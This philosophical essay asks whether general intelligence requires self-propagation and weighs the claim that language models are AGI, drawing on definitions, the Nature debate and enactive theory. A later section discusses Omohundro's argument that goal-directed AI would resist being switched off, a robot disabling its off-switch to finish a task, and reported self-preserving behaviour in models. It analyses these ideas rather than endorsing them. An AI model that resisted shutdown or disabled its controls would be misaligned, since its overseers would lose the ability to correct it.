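# Does general intelligence require self-propagation? The criterion and the claim that language models are AGI

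## What the criterion says and what definitions of AGI ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial system with broad, human-level cognitive ability. The term caught on among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces its popularity to frustration with a field that seemed to have narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The field still has no agreed definition of AGI. This matters more now that language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, can write software, draft mathematical proofs and answer questions on almost any subject. Some computer scientists conclude that AGI has already arrived, a claim published again in 2026.

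In the simplest version of the disagreement, one person calls a language model AGI because of what it can do, and another denies that it is AGI because it cannot keep itself in existence. Engineers built the model, other people pay for its electricity and replace its broken servers, and if they all stopped work it would stop too. The two may agree about every test score but disagree about whether everything generally intelligent keeps itself going. The premise that it does may be called the self-propagation criterion. The denial also needs a second premise, that language models fail to keep themselves going. That looks obvious, though a few writers dispute it, arguing that people do the propagating for the models.

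### What has to keep going, and for what

"Self-propagation" can refer to several properties, and a system can have one without the others. Self-maintenance is activity that preserves the conditions a system needs to exist. A mule does this for decades and leaves no offspring. Self-replication means producing copies that can also produce copies, which a computer worm does without repairing anything. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if, together with its machines and industry, it could continue indefinitely without humans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has based a definition of AGI on roughly this idea. A survival drive is a tendency rather than an ability. A system might try hard to avoid being switched off and always fail, or be very capable of protecting itself but have no inclination to do so.

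Whether a system meets the criterion also depends on what counts as the "self". A bee colony reproduces even though its workers seldom breed, and humanity can make steel, antibiotics and microchips from scratch even though no single human could. The choice is awkward for language models because the candidates have such different lifespans. A running conversation may last minutes, the file of numerical weights behind it may last years, and the family of models continues through successors that a company's staff train. Anyone who says that a language model does not persist has to specify which of these they mean, and whether the requirement applies to the individual, the lineage or the population.

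Self-propagation might be thought necessary for life, for agency or for intelligence, and only the claim about intelligence directly contradicts the claim that language models are AGI. The idea that living things must maintain themselves is fairly ordinary, and one tradition in biology defines life by autopoiesis, the self-production by which a cell makes its own components and boundary. Someone who calls a language model AGI can accept this, since they need not think the model is alive. The claim about agency, the capacity to act for goals, is more contentious. On some accounts, a goal is a system's own only if it arises from the system's need to maintain itself. One could accept this too and still call language models intelligent, but would then have to say that intelligence can exist without agency.

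Even that version has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, self-propagation is constitutive of intelligence, meaning that it is part of what intelligence is. On the weak reading, it is instrumental, meaning that it is only a means that intelligent systems tend to use, because a system that has stopped can no longer pursue anything. The readings differ on a machine that has all the cognitive abilities of an educated adult but relies on a human crew to keep it powered for ever. This machine is generally intelligent on the instrumental reading, since it lacks only a useful skill that it doesn't need, but not on the constitutive reading.

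A mathematician on a ventilator cannot survive unaided but can still prove theorems, which seems to support the instrumental reading. A defender of the constitutive reading can fairly reply that the mathematician's cells still rebuild themselves, so some self-maintenance remains. But this reply changes the requirement from the ability to stay alive without help to a kind of chemistry, and the defender then has to explain why reasoning should depend on that chemistry.

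### Early definitions

The definitions that AI researchers have mostly used contain none of this vocabulary, though some come near it. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited the 2007 volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, conceded that the term was not fully well defined and described it loosely. An AGI would have a reasonable degree of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control", would solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and would learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers created it. "Autonomous self-control" is the phrase closest to the criterion. On its natural reading, however, it means directing one's own behaviour, such as choosing which problem to take up and when to change approach, and a monk who lives entirely on alms can do that.

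Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of the field, proposed an employment test in *AI Magazine* in 2005. He argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do, and he favoured building educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. Those jobs include upkeep work by electricians, power-station operators and technicians in chip factories, so machines that passed the test in all of them would have many of the skills that a self-sufficient population needs. But the test is weaker than the criterion, because a robot electrician that relies on humans for repairs would still pass.

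Later definitions dropped even those skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later proposal, the "coffee test", required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then came to cover only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, from any task at a computer to most of the "economically valuable" ones. A system that meets such a definition may be unable to change a fuse. Definitions narrowed as physical abilities proved hard to build, which is a poor reason to think that bodies are irrelevant to intelligence. Still, recent usage supports the criterion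 less than older usage did.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most exact definition on offer comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The universal intelligence of the agent is

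$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward in the same way.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
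- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the result, adds these totals over all the environments, after multiplying each by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in one rather complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. Nobody can compute the exact value for a real system, since no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and leave building a practical test to later work.

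No term in the formula represents the agent's survival. Survival can affect the result only through $V$, when an agent that dies early collects less reward than it would have collected alive. In two toy environments that illustrate this, a machine can either conserve itself or overload its motor. Overloading stops the machine permanently, so nothing it does afterwards has any effect or earns any reward. Both environments begin with a signal that carries no reward but identifies the environment.

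In the first environment, Patrol, the machine earns 1/2 in round one, 1/4 in round two, 1/8 in round three and so on, for as long as it is running. A machine that always conserves itself collects 1 in total, while one that overloads in round one collects 1/2. In the second environment, Rescue, overloading in round one saves a life and immediately earns 1, but overloading later earns nothing. Conserving earns 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 1/2. No strategy collects more than 1 in either environment, so both belong to $E$. Suppose the shortest program for Patrol is 10 bits long and the shortest for Rescue is 11. Patrol then has twice the weight of Rescue.

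| Agent | Reward in Patrol | Reward in Rescue | Contribution to Υ, in units of 2⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always conserves | 1 | 1/2 | 2 × 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| Always overloads in round one | 1/2 | 1 | 2 × 1/2 + 1 = 2 |
| Conserves in Patrol, overloads in Rescue | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 |

The agent that always survives scores higher than the agent that always destroys itself, but only because Patrol has the shorter program. If the two program lengths were swapped, the ranking of these two agents would reverse. The third agent scores highest under any weights, because it survives where survival earns more reward, destroys itself where that earns more, and loses no credit for doing so.

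Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying Yes and forfeits it by saying No. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player is saying Yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots any player who says Yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say No and live. Legg and Hutter hold that Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. In discussing how to test animals, they also remark that if survival or number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

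Legg and Hutter's survey does include definitions that mention survival. The psychologist Anne Anastasi defines intelligence as the combination of abilities required for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", and the engineer Kevin Warwick defines it as the mental ability "to sustain successful life". Legg and Hutter treat both as similar to their own definition, with survival as one kind of success among many. This reading favours their formula. If Warwick meant that sustaining life is the success that counts, then the formula drops his central requirement by generalising to other kinds of success.

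A deeper objection is that the formula treats the agent, $\pi$, as a function that gives an output for every possible history, and a function cannot die. The formula can represent death only as it does in Patrol and Rescue, as a state of the environment in which the agent's outputs no longer matter. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls this way of thinking "computational dualism", after Descartes' separation of mind from body. He argues that software acts on the world only through hardware, so a claim about how well a system will do cannot rest on the software alone. He adds that a suitable choice of reference computer can make any software agent optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice can change the ranking of agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the computer is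 simple.

So the formula assumes, rather than shows, that the constitutive reading is false, because it places the agent outside the world that could destroy it. Legg and Hutter defend this step on practical grounds. They want to know how well a machine performs, so they set aside its inner workings and anything else without a measurable effect on performance. Anyone who shares that interest will find the definition adequate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still places "Universal AI", the theoretical ideal behind the formula, at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

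### Adaptation and learning

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This is closer to the situation of an organism, which also never has enough time or information. Legg and Hutter object that the clause about resources is either superfluous, if every real system has limits anyway, or wrong, because a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human merely for having a smaller brain. Wang's condition doesn't require a precarious existence, since a program with a fixed allowance of memory and time satisfies it even if the program's existence is secure and it never has to earn the allowance.

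François Chollet, a former Google engineer, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His ARC-AGI test, first released in 2019, shows a system a few examples of coloured squares changing from one pattern to another. The system has to work out the rule and use it to complete a new grid. According to Bennett's summary of Chollet's view, an AGI acquires skills at least as well as a human does. This definition doesn't depend on who keeps the system running.

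Bennett's own definition comes closer than any of these to describing a living thing. He treats body, environment and goals as one system, counts the energy a system needs to adapt, and defines AGI as an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human one. Such a scientist needs autonomy, agency and motives, and must plan experiments and balance exploration against profit. This might lead to a requirement of self-maintenance if motives have to come from a body with needs. But human scientists rarely repair the laboratories they work in, and Bennett does not include self-maintenance in the definition.

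### The definitions in current use

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about work that is valuable to whoever pays for it, though a person who favours the self-propagation criterion might read that criterion into the words "highly autonomous". OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered a financial threshold, an AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. Such a system could pay for its own electricity many times over, but the profit would go to its owners, and the threshold doesn't require the system to spend any of it on itself.

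In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by performance and generality. The scale runs from "No AI" through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the upper thresholds: a Virtuoso system matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Superhuman one outperforms every human. Morris told Scientific American that the team deliberately graded what a system can do, not how it does it. The scale covers nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills, so it excludes hardware repair by design. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, adds a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

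*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological map of human abilities, and gives equal weight to ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and newer models have since overtaken both. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to assess the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

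They then list other kinds of AI that they distinguish from AGI and that could arrive before or after it. One is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". This is close to the self-propagation criterion, but they treat it as separate from AGI. On their account, a program of modest intelligence could sustain itself, and an AGI could depend entirely on people to keep it running. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, so the distinction was not drawn just to make it easier to announce AGI.

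Hendrycks and colleagues do count one kind of continuity over time, the ability to store long-term memories. They gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for it and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. This is a separate issue from the complaint that a language model does not persist. A system could remember everything that happened to it and do nothing to stay in existence, and bacteria maintain themselves without this kind of memory.

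One can therefore deny that language models are AGI without mentioning survival. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement: task performance, economic substitution, place in an ordering of capabilities, psychometric profile or efficiency in acquiring skills. Persistence is not on the list. He also includes a sixth position, held by sceptics who reject any such unit. He then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and finds that it holds only under the performance-based definitions. Under the economic ones, it can't be judged without evidence that machines are replacing labour. He did the sorting and scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer systems.

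There are exceptions outside these families. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes three levels of AGI and reserves the highest for a system that, given a goal, can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". This removes humans from the system's development, which is a large part of how language models now continue from one generation to the next. But the condition concerns improvement, and a system might redesign itself while people keep its data centre running. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and makes sustained "maintenance closure" a condition of "Full AGI". A lower level, "Self-Improving AI", already includes maintenance closure, with a threshold of 0.8 and a period of seven days. This resembles self-maintenance, but the surrounding conditions deal with tools, software interfaces and rates of improvement, so the system seems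 to need only to keep itself working as software, which is much less than an organism maintains.

### Autonomy in work

Much of the apparent support for the criterion comes from the word "autonomous", which has two uses. A system is autonomous in its work if it can take a goal, choose the steps and carry them out without a human correcting it. OpenAI's charter requires this, Bennett's artificial scientist needs it, and Goertzel and Pennachin's self-control is an early version of it. A self-propagating system is autonomous in maintaining its own existence, because it secures the energy, parts and copies it needs to keep going. A computer worm has some of this second kind of autonomy but can do no useful job. A language-model agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, may have a good deal of autonomy in its work and still stop running when its operator closes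 the account.

The criterion and the definitions overlap in long tasks. An agent that has to work for a month must notice when a process has crashed, stay within its budget for computing time and save its notes where it can find them again. These are small acts of self-maintenance, and an employer could reasonably insist on them, but they are means of finishing the job. If the last step of the job is to shut down the server the agent runs on, doing so completes the job and makes the agent no less autonomous in OpenAI's sense.

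## The argument that language models have general intelligence without agency

In February 2026, *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", a commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They accept that language models do not set their own goals, but they think general intelligence does not require this. A common argument for the self-propagation criterion is that intelligence requires goals, and that having goals creates a need to survive. If Chen and his colleagues are right, the first step of that argument is wrong.

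Chen and his colleagues start by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They refine this to "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", a phrase the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) quotes in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. Clear cases show roughly how much is sufficient. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it however good its arithmetic. In extracts published in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they admit that there is no sharp line between having general intelligence and lacking it, and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

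The commentary's benchmark is the individual person. According to Erika Johnson, who described it for the University of California, it does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike architecture, or abilities beyond the human range. No person has mastered every cognitive task, so a machine doesn't need to either.

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific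 discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and his colleagues say the leading models have reached the first two tiers. They add that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they ask us to judge machines the same way.

In most of these tests, a judge starts a conversation or an examiner sets a problem, and the system responds. A system could get full marks with or without goals of its own, so the scores cannot settle whether general intelligence requires them.

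### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and his colleagues argue that a system can be intelligent without initiating anything. They concede that present models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents usually start only when a user gives them a task. But they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they understand as "a system that produces accurate answers only when queried", and they argue that such an oracle would count as intelligent. They suggest that people think intelligence requires autonomy because humans have both, and because autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a different question. Johnson reports that, in their view, the growing autonomy of AI systems does not make them more intelligent, although it does make responsible design and shared governance urgent.

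In the discussion on Daily Nous, Will Conner thought this argument needed much more support. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Language models would then fail to qualify, and the comparison with the oracle gives someone who holds this view little reason to drop it. Conner also noted that Chen and his colleagues deny that autonomy is constitutive of intelligence, while their opponents claim only that it is necessary. Something can be necessary without being constitutive. A player must be alive to win a chess tournament, but being alive is no part of skill at chess. Self-maintenance might likewise be a precondition of intelligence without being part of it.

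If the oracle is possible and intelligent, it would still be a counterexample to the weaker claim. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in the thread *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), argued that it isn't a genuine counterexample, because people believed a god spoke through the oracle, so it had purposes and chose to be silent between questions. This is a fair point about Delphi, but it doesn't apply to the example, since Chen and his colleagues specify a system that only answers questions.

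The same commenter had a better argument. We call a response intelligent only in relation to a goal it serves. If the user supplies the goal, the intelligence is partly the user's, as it is with a calculator. General intelligence also means coping with new and open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system has to work out for itself what is worth doing. If it can't, it has only a set of abilities, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever chooses among them.

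The weak point is the inference that if a goal is borrowed, the intelligence used to achieve it must be borrowed too. Suppose a client who reads no Japanese asks a translator for an English version of a Japanese contract. The client supplies the goal but can't have supplied the intelligence in the translation, because the client could not have translated any of it. The argument also wrongly treats facing a new problem as the same thing as lacking a goal. A mathematician asked to prove a conjecture that nobody has proved faces a very new problem but knows exactly what the goal is.

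Part of the commenter's point still holds. A long task requires many smaller goals that nobody has listed, and a system that could not form them would be of little use outside an examination. But a reply in the same thread pointed to work in which language models that write out their reasoning set subgoals, track which ones they have met and go back when an approach fails. The reply also described the absence of larger goals as "more like a product choice". Companies want predictable products, and a model that started its own projects would be a safety risk. Cédric Colas and others have already studied agents that generate their own goals.

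If that is right, requiring self-set goals has an odd consequence. An engineer could make a question-answering model generally intelligent by adding a routine that proposes goals and chooses among them, without improving the model's reasoning. A defender of the requirement can reply that the routine's goals are still the engineer's. The defender must then explain what would make a goal the system's own, and some philosophers appeal to self-maintenance to do so.

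*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a published response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, also mentions goals, but its main objection is that good benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexible ability. Companies can train models on the tests or on similar material, and the same behaviour can come from very different processes. The paper cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a later comparison, language models often agreed with human judges about the reliability of news sources, but gave confident verdicts where the humans withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

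They add that the original idea of AGI included "autonomous goal-directed behavior", and that language models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate tasks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the originals, but in that definition the environment supplies the agent's rewards, so an agent can score highly without originating any goals. A goal can also persist when someone else sets it, as an employee's does when the boss wants the same thing every year. The complaint is reasonable if it means that models lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, but that is a matter of degree, and newer systems have improved. It doesn't show that an intelligent system has to choose its own goals.

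### Whether there is a self to be intelligent

Chen and his colleagues also reply to the objection that language models lack a sense of self. One participant in the Leiter Reports thread thought this left out a more basic problem, since something can be intelligent only if it is a "something". On his view, no natural boundary separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one user's conversation from another's. He argued that companies drew these lines to give customers a recognisable product, and that one could equally describe all of it as a single mass of electrical activity. By contrast, Immanuel Kant and Karl Marx were two thinkers with separate bodies, and no company had to draw the line between them.

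It can be hard to say how many intelligences there are and where each one stops. This should interest a defender of the self-propagation criterion, because an organism maintains its boundary through its own activity. But we can often leave the question open. Nicolas Bourbaki, the supposed author of a long series of mathematics textbooks, was a changing group of French mathematicians. A reader who didn't know this could still tell that the books took intelligence to write. The boundary matters when someone asks whether the same thing continues over time, but a test of ability at a given moment doesn't require an answer to that.

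### Objections that have nothing to do with survival

Most of the published criticism of the claim that language models are AGI rests on grounds other than self-propagation. The critics would probably still object if a language model acquired its own power station, chip factory and repair robots.

Feser finds three faults in the definition. First, it explains intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks, which is circular if a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence. Second, it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as "yellow metal" is too broad to distinguish gold from pyrite. Third, it lists mathematics, language and science, which follow from intelligence but are not its essence. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. This account does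 not require an intelligent thing to have goals or stay alive.

He denies that computers do any of this. He argues that programs respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so they can only simulate thought, as a stage conjuror can only simulate magic, however good the tricks. The comparison assumes that a process that follows physical form can never amount to a grasp of meaning, which is the point in dispute. It would apply equally to a computer that built its own spare parts.

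In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) rejects functionalism, the view that a system is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers built language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so testing them by whether their text looks thoughtful is circular. He prefers to say that a model behaves "as if" it knew the law. He tentatively describes intelligence as an inner state that includes an impulse to raise and resolve doubts in a changing world. The word "impulse" comes close to describing agency, but a creature could have this impulse without caring whether it survived.

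Salvaggio's charge of circularity is strong against the lowest tier of the evidence, where the aim is to pass for human, but weaker against the expert tier. He accepts that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Similarly, an olympiad proof is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it or how it sounds. His objection is stronger for tasks in which the words are supposed to convey something, such as consoling a lonely person or describing a police beating from experience.

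In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that language models are less mysterious than humans because people built them and their known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain what they do. He thinks establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. But no physical system could meet this requirement once science had explained its behaviour. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, humans would no longer count as intelligent by the same reasoning.

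*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to the question in the commentary's title. It describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the right answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Requiring self-propagation would not separate those abilities.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, comes closest to the criterion. In both discussion threads he pointed out that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could in principle pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. This is a stronger objection to the oracle than the complaints about agency, because a look-up table also gives accurate answers only when queried. Maudlin concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. He would find the inference from behaviour to intelligence much more plausible for a living being, even a silicon-based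 alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. In his argument, then, life is evidence that makes it more likely that the answers come from a process like ours. A machine whose workings we understood well enough might provide the same evidence without being alive.

### Where a drive to survive comes from

The case for separating intelligence from survival predates the *Nature* commentary. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, and in animals it came from natural selection. Creatures that tried to stay alive and reproduce left more descendants, so even very simple organisms have these goals as instincts, and intelligence evolved because it served them. AI systems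 have no such history, so Zador and LeCun conclude that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and that people can set whatever goals they like.

Zador and LeCun's examples don't fully support this conclusion. Orangutans are clever and largely solitary, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. This is evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, which is what Zador and LeCun most wanted to show. But both animals try hard to stay alive, so they aren't evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive. For that claim, Zador and LeCun have only the argument from origins, which doesn't rule out sources of the drive other than selection.

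In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry expects AI to develop instincts for self-preservation only if people let it evolve by blind natural selection. He thinks developers currently select models for obedience and friendliness, much as breeders select dogs. But Dan Hendrycks, who defines AGI separately from self-sustaining AI, believes that competition between companies already exposes AI to natural selection. Both attribute the drive for self-preservation to selection, and neither claims that greater intelligence alone makes a system selfish.

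In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building an AI that is intelligent without being an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain the data it receives and use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. They propose it because they fear what very capable agents might do, including what they might do to avoid being switched off. A proposal can't prove that great intelligence is possible without agency, but these researchers, who take a survival drive in machines very seriously, think a designer could leave that drive out.

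The drive to survive could instead arise from a system's other goals. The classic source for this argument is Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that a system with almost any goal, even a robot built only to play chess, will tend to protect itself unless its designers take precautions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives the same argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He says that an intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, so it "will derive this goal" without being told to.

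In Omohundro's argument, a system with a goal predicts that being switched off would make the goal less likely to succeed, so it acts to prevent this. The system has to be able to predict and plan before it can acquire the drive to survive, so the drive cannot be what makes it intelligent. If the drive were part of intelligence, Omohundro would not need to derive it. The argument therefore supports the instrumental reading of the criterion but not the constitutive one.

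It also makes the drive depend on the goal. Scientist AI would have no goal to start from, and the same reasoning would lead a machine to destroy itself if its goal required that.

Melanie Mitchell doubts even the instrumental claim. She points out in the same essay that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not begin by accumulating resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Suppose a robot has a 95 per cent chance of bringing the coffee if nobody interferes, and a one in a thousand chance of being switched off on the way. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of success by 0.95 × 0.001, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If disabling the switch takes a minute or annoys the owner, and the robot gives any weight to time or annoyance, it will leave the switch alone. But if it cares only about the coffee and disabling the switch has no drawback, even this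 tiny gain is a reason to do it, and a robot with a task that lasts for decades would gain far more. Mitchell is right that intelligent behaviour need not include self-protection. Whether it does depends on the goal and on what else the system cares about, so here too the drive is not part of intelligence itself.

Researchers have reported behaviour in language models that seems self-preserving. The essay in Quanta Magazine attributes this behaviour to the instructions people gave the models. If the models did have a derived survival drive, Omohundro's prediction would be correct and the models would be dangerous in a new way, but acquiring the drive would not have made them generally intelligent.

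Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who appears in the same essay, thinks Hinton has the order backwards. He argues that a system that maintained itself would care first about existing and only then about anybody's task. If such a robot were close to overheating, it might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. Di Paolo is describing what it would take for a machine to care about its survival, and someone could accept his account and still think that a machine that doesn't care can reason. To get from this to the self-propagation criterion, he would also need to show that a system has to care in order to think.

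### People who depend on others

Nobody in this dispute doubts that people have general intelligence, so people are a good test of what it requires. Isaac Newton, for example, had no children, and being unable to have children does not make a person worse at reasoning. General intelligence therefore does not require the individual to reproduce.

General intelligence does not require people to keep themselves alive unaided either, as the earlier case of the mathematician on a ventilator suggests. Chen and his colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence does not depend on movement. He is an even better example of intelligence without self-sufficiency, because he relied on other people to feed and move him for decades. Even a wish to survive seems unnecessary, since someone on hunger strike who is ready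 to die for a cause can still argue, plan and negotiate.

The best reply available to a defender of the criterion is that all these people still have living bodies and belong to a species that propagates itself. Hawking's carers were human too, so humanity was looking after one of its own members, whereas language models depend on humans, who are a different kind of thing from them.

The appeal to the species explains where human intelligence came from, but not why an individual should need the species to be intelligent now. If a plague killed everyone but one woman, the species could no longer propagate itself, but she would be as intelligent as before. Or suppose that benevolent aliens took over all farming, medicine and childbirth until humans had forgotten how to do any of it. Humanity would then depend on another kind of being, as language models do. People might become lazy and would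 be vulnerable, but they could still learn languages and prove theorems.

The appeal to the living body is harder to answer. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) takes embodiment to be a self-producing system's dependence on its environment, which therefore matters to the system, and not just the possession of physical parts. Hawking was fully embodied in this sense. His illness made him depend on more things, and each of them mattered to him. Conner similarly objects that Hawking was a human being with a body and purposes of his own, so he can't stand in for a mind that has neither.

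Human cases can't avoid this problem, because every human who reasons also has a metabolism. Chen and his colleagues mention a brain in a vat, but its cells would also be alive. They also mention a disembodied alien that communicates by radio, which most people would probably accept as intelligent. Maudlin could reply that people accept this because they assume something living is at the other end. The remaining cases are the machines themselves, and the two sides disagree about whether those are intelligent.

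The human examples refute the criterion if it requires children, independence or a wish to live, but they can't refute it if it requires only a living body. They don't support that version either, because everyone known to reason also has a liver, and nobody thinks a liver is part of reasoning. Bruiger suggests that metabolism is different because a system's surroundings matter to it only if it depends on them for its existence.

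## Agency as self-maintenance, applied to language models

The link between depending on something and caring about it owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared organisms with lifeless things in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by remaining the same matter, but an organism must keep replacing its matter, by taking in food and getting rid of waste, or it dies. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism is concerned with continuing to exist. He thought machines that steer themselves by feedback were different because they exist whether running or switched off. A language model is like these machines, since its weights can sit on a disk for a year and work just as well afterwards.

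But constant activity can't be enough for concern. A candle flame also lasts only by taking in fresh material, and nobody thinks it is concerned about going out. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela offered a sharper distinction with their theory of autopoiesis. A cell's membrane holds together the chemicals that react inside it, and those reactions produce the membrane, whereas a flame doesn't produce its wax or wick. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace to this theory the idea of autonomy used in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, but they add that later work extended the theory and perhaps departed from it.

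Enactive theory departed from Maturana and Varela's view that autopoiesis gives living things no purposes. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, dates the change to 2002, when Varela and Andreas Weber drew on Jonas to propose that autopoiesis does give them purposes. On their view, a cell has the goal of continuing to produce itself, and things are good or bad for it depending on whether they help it do so. Barrett also argues that enactive writers define value ambiguously.

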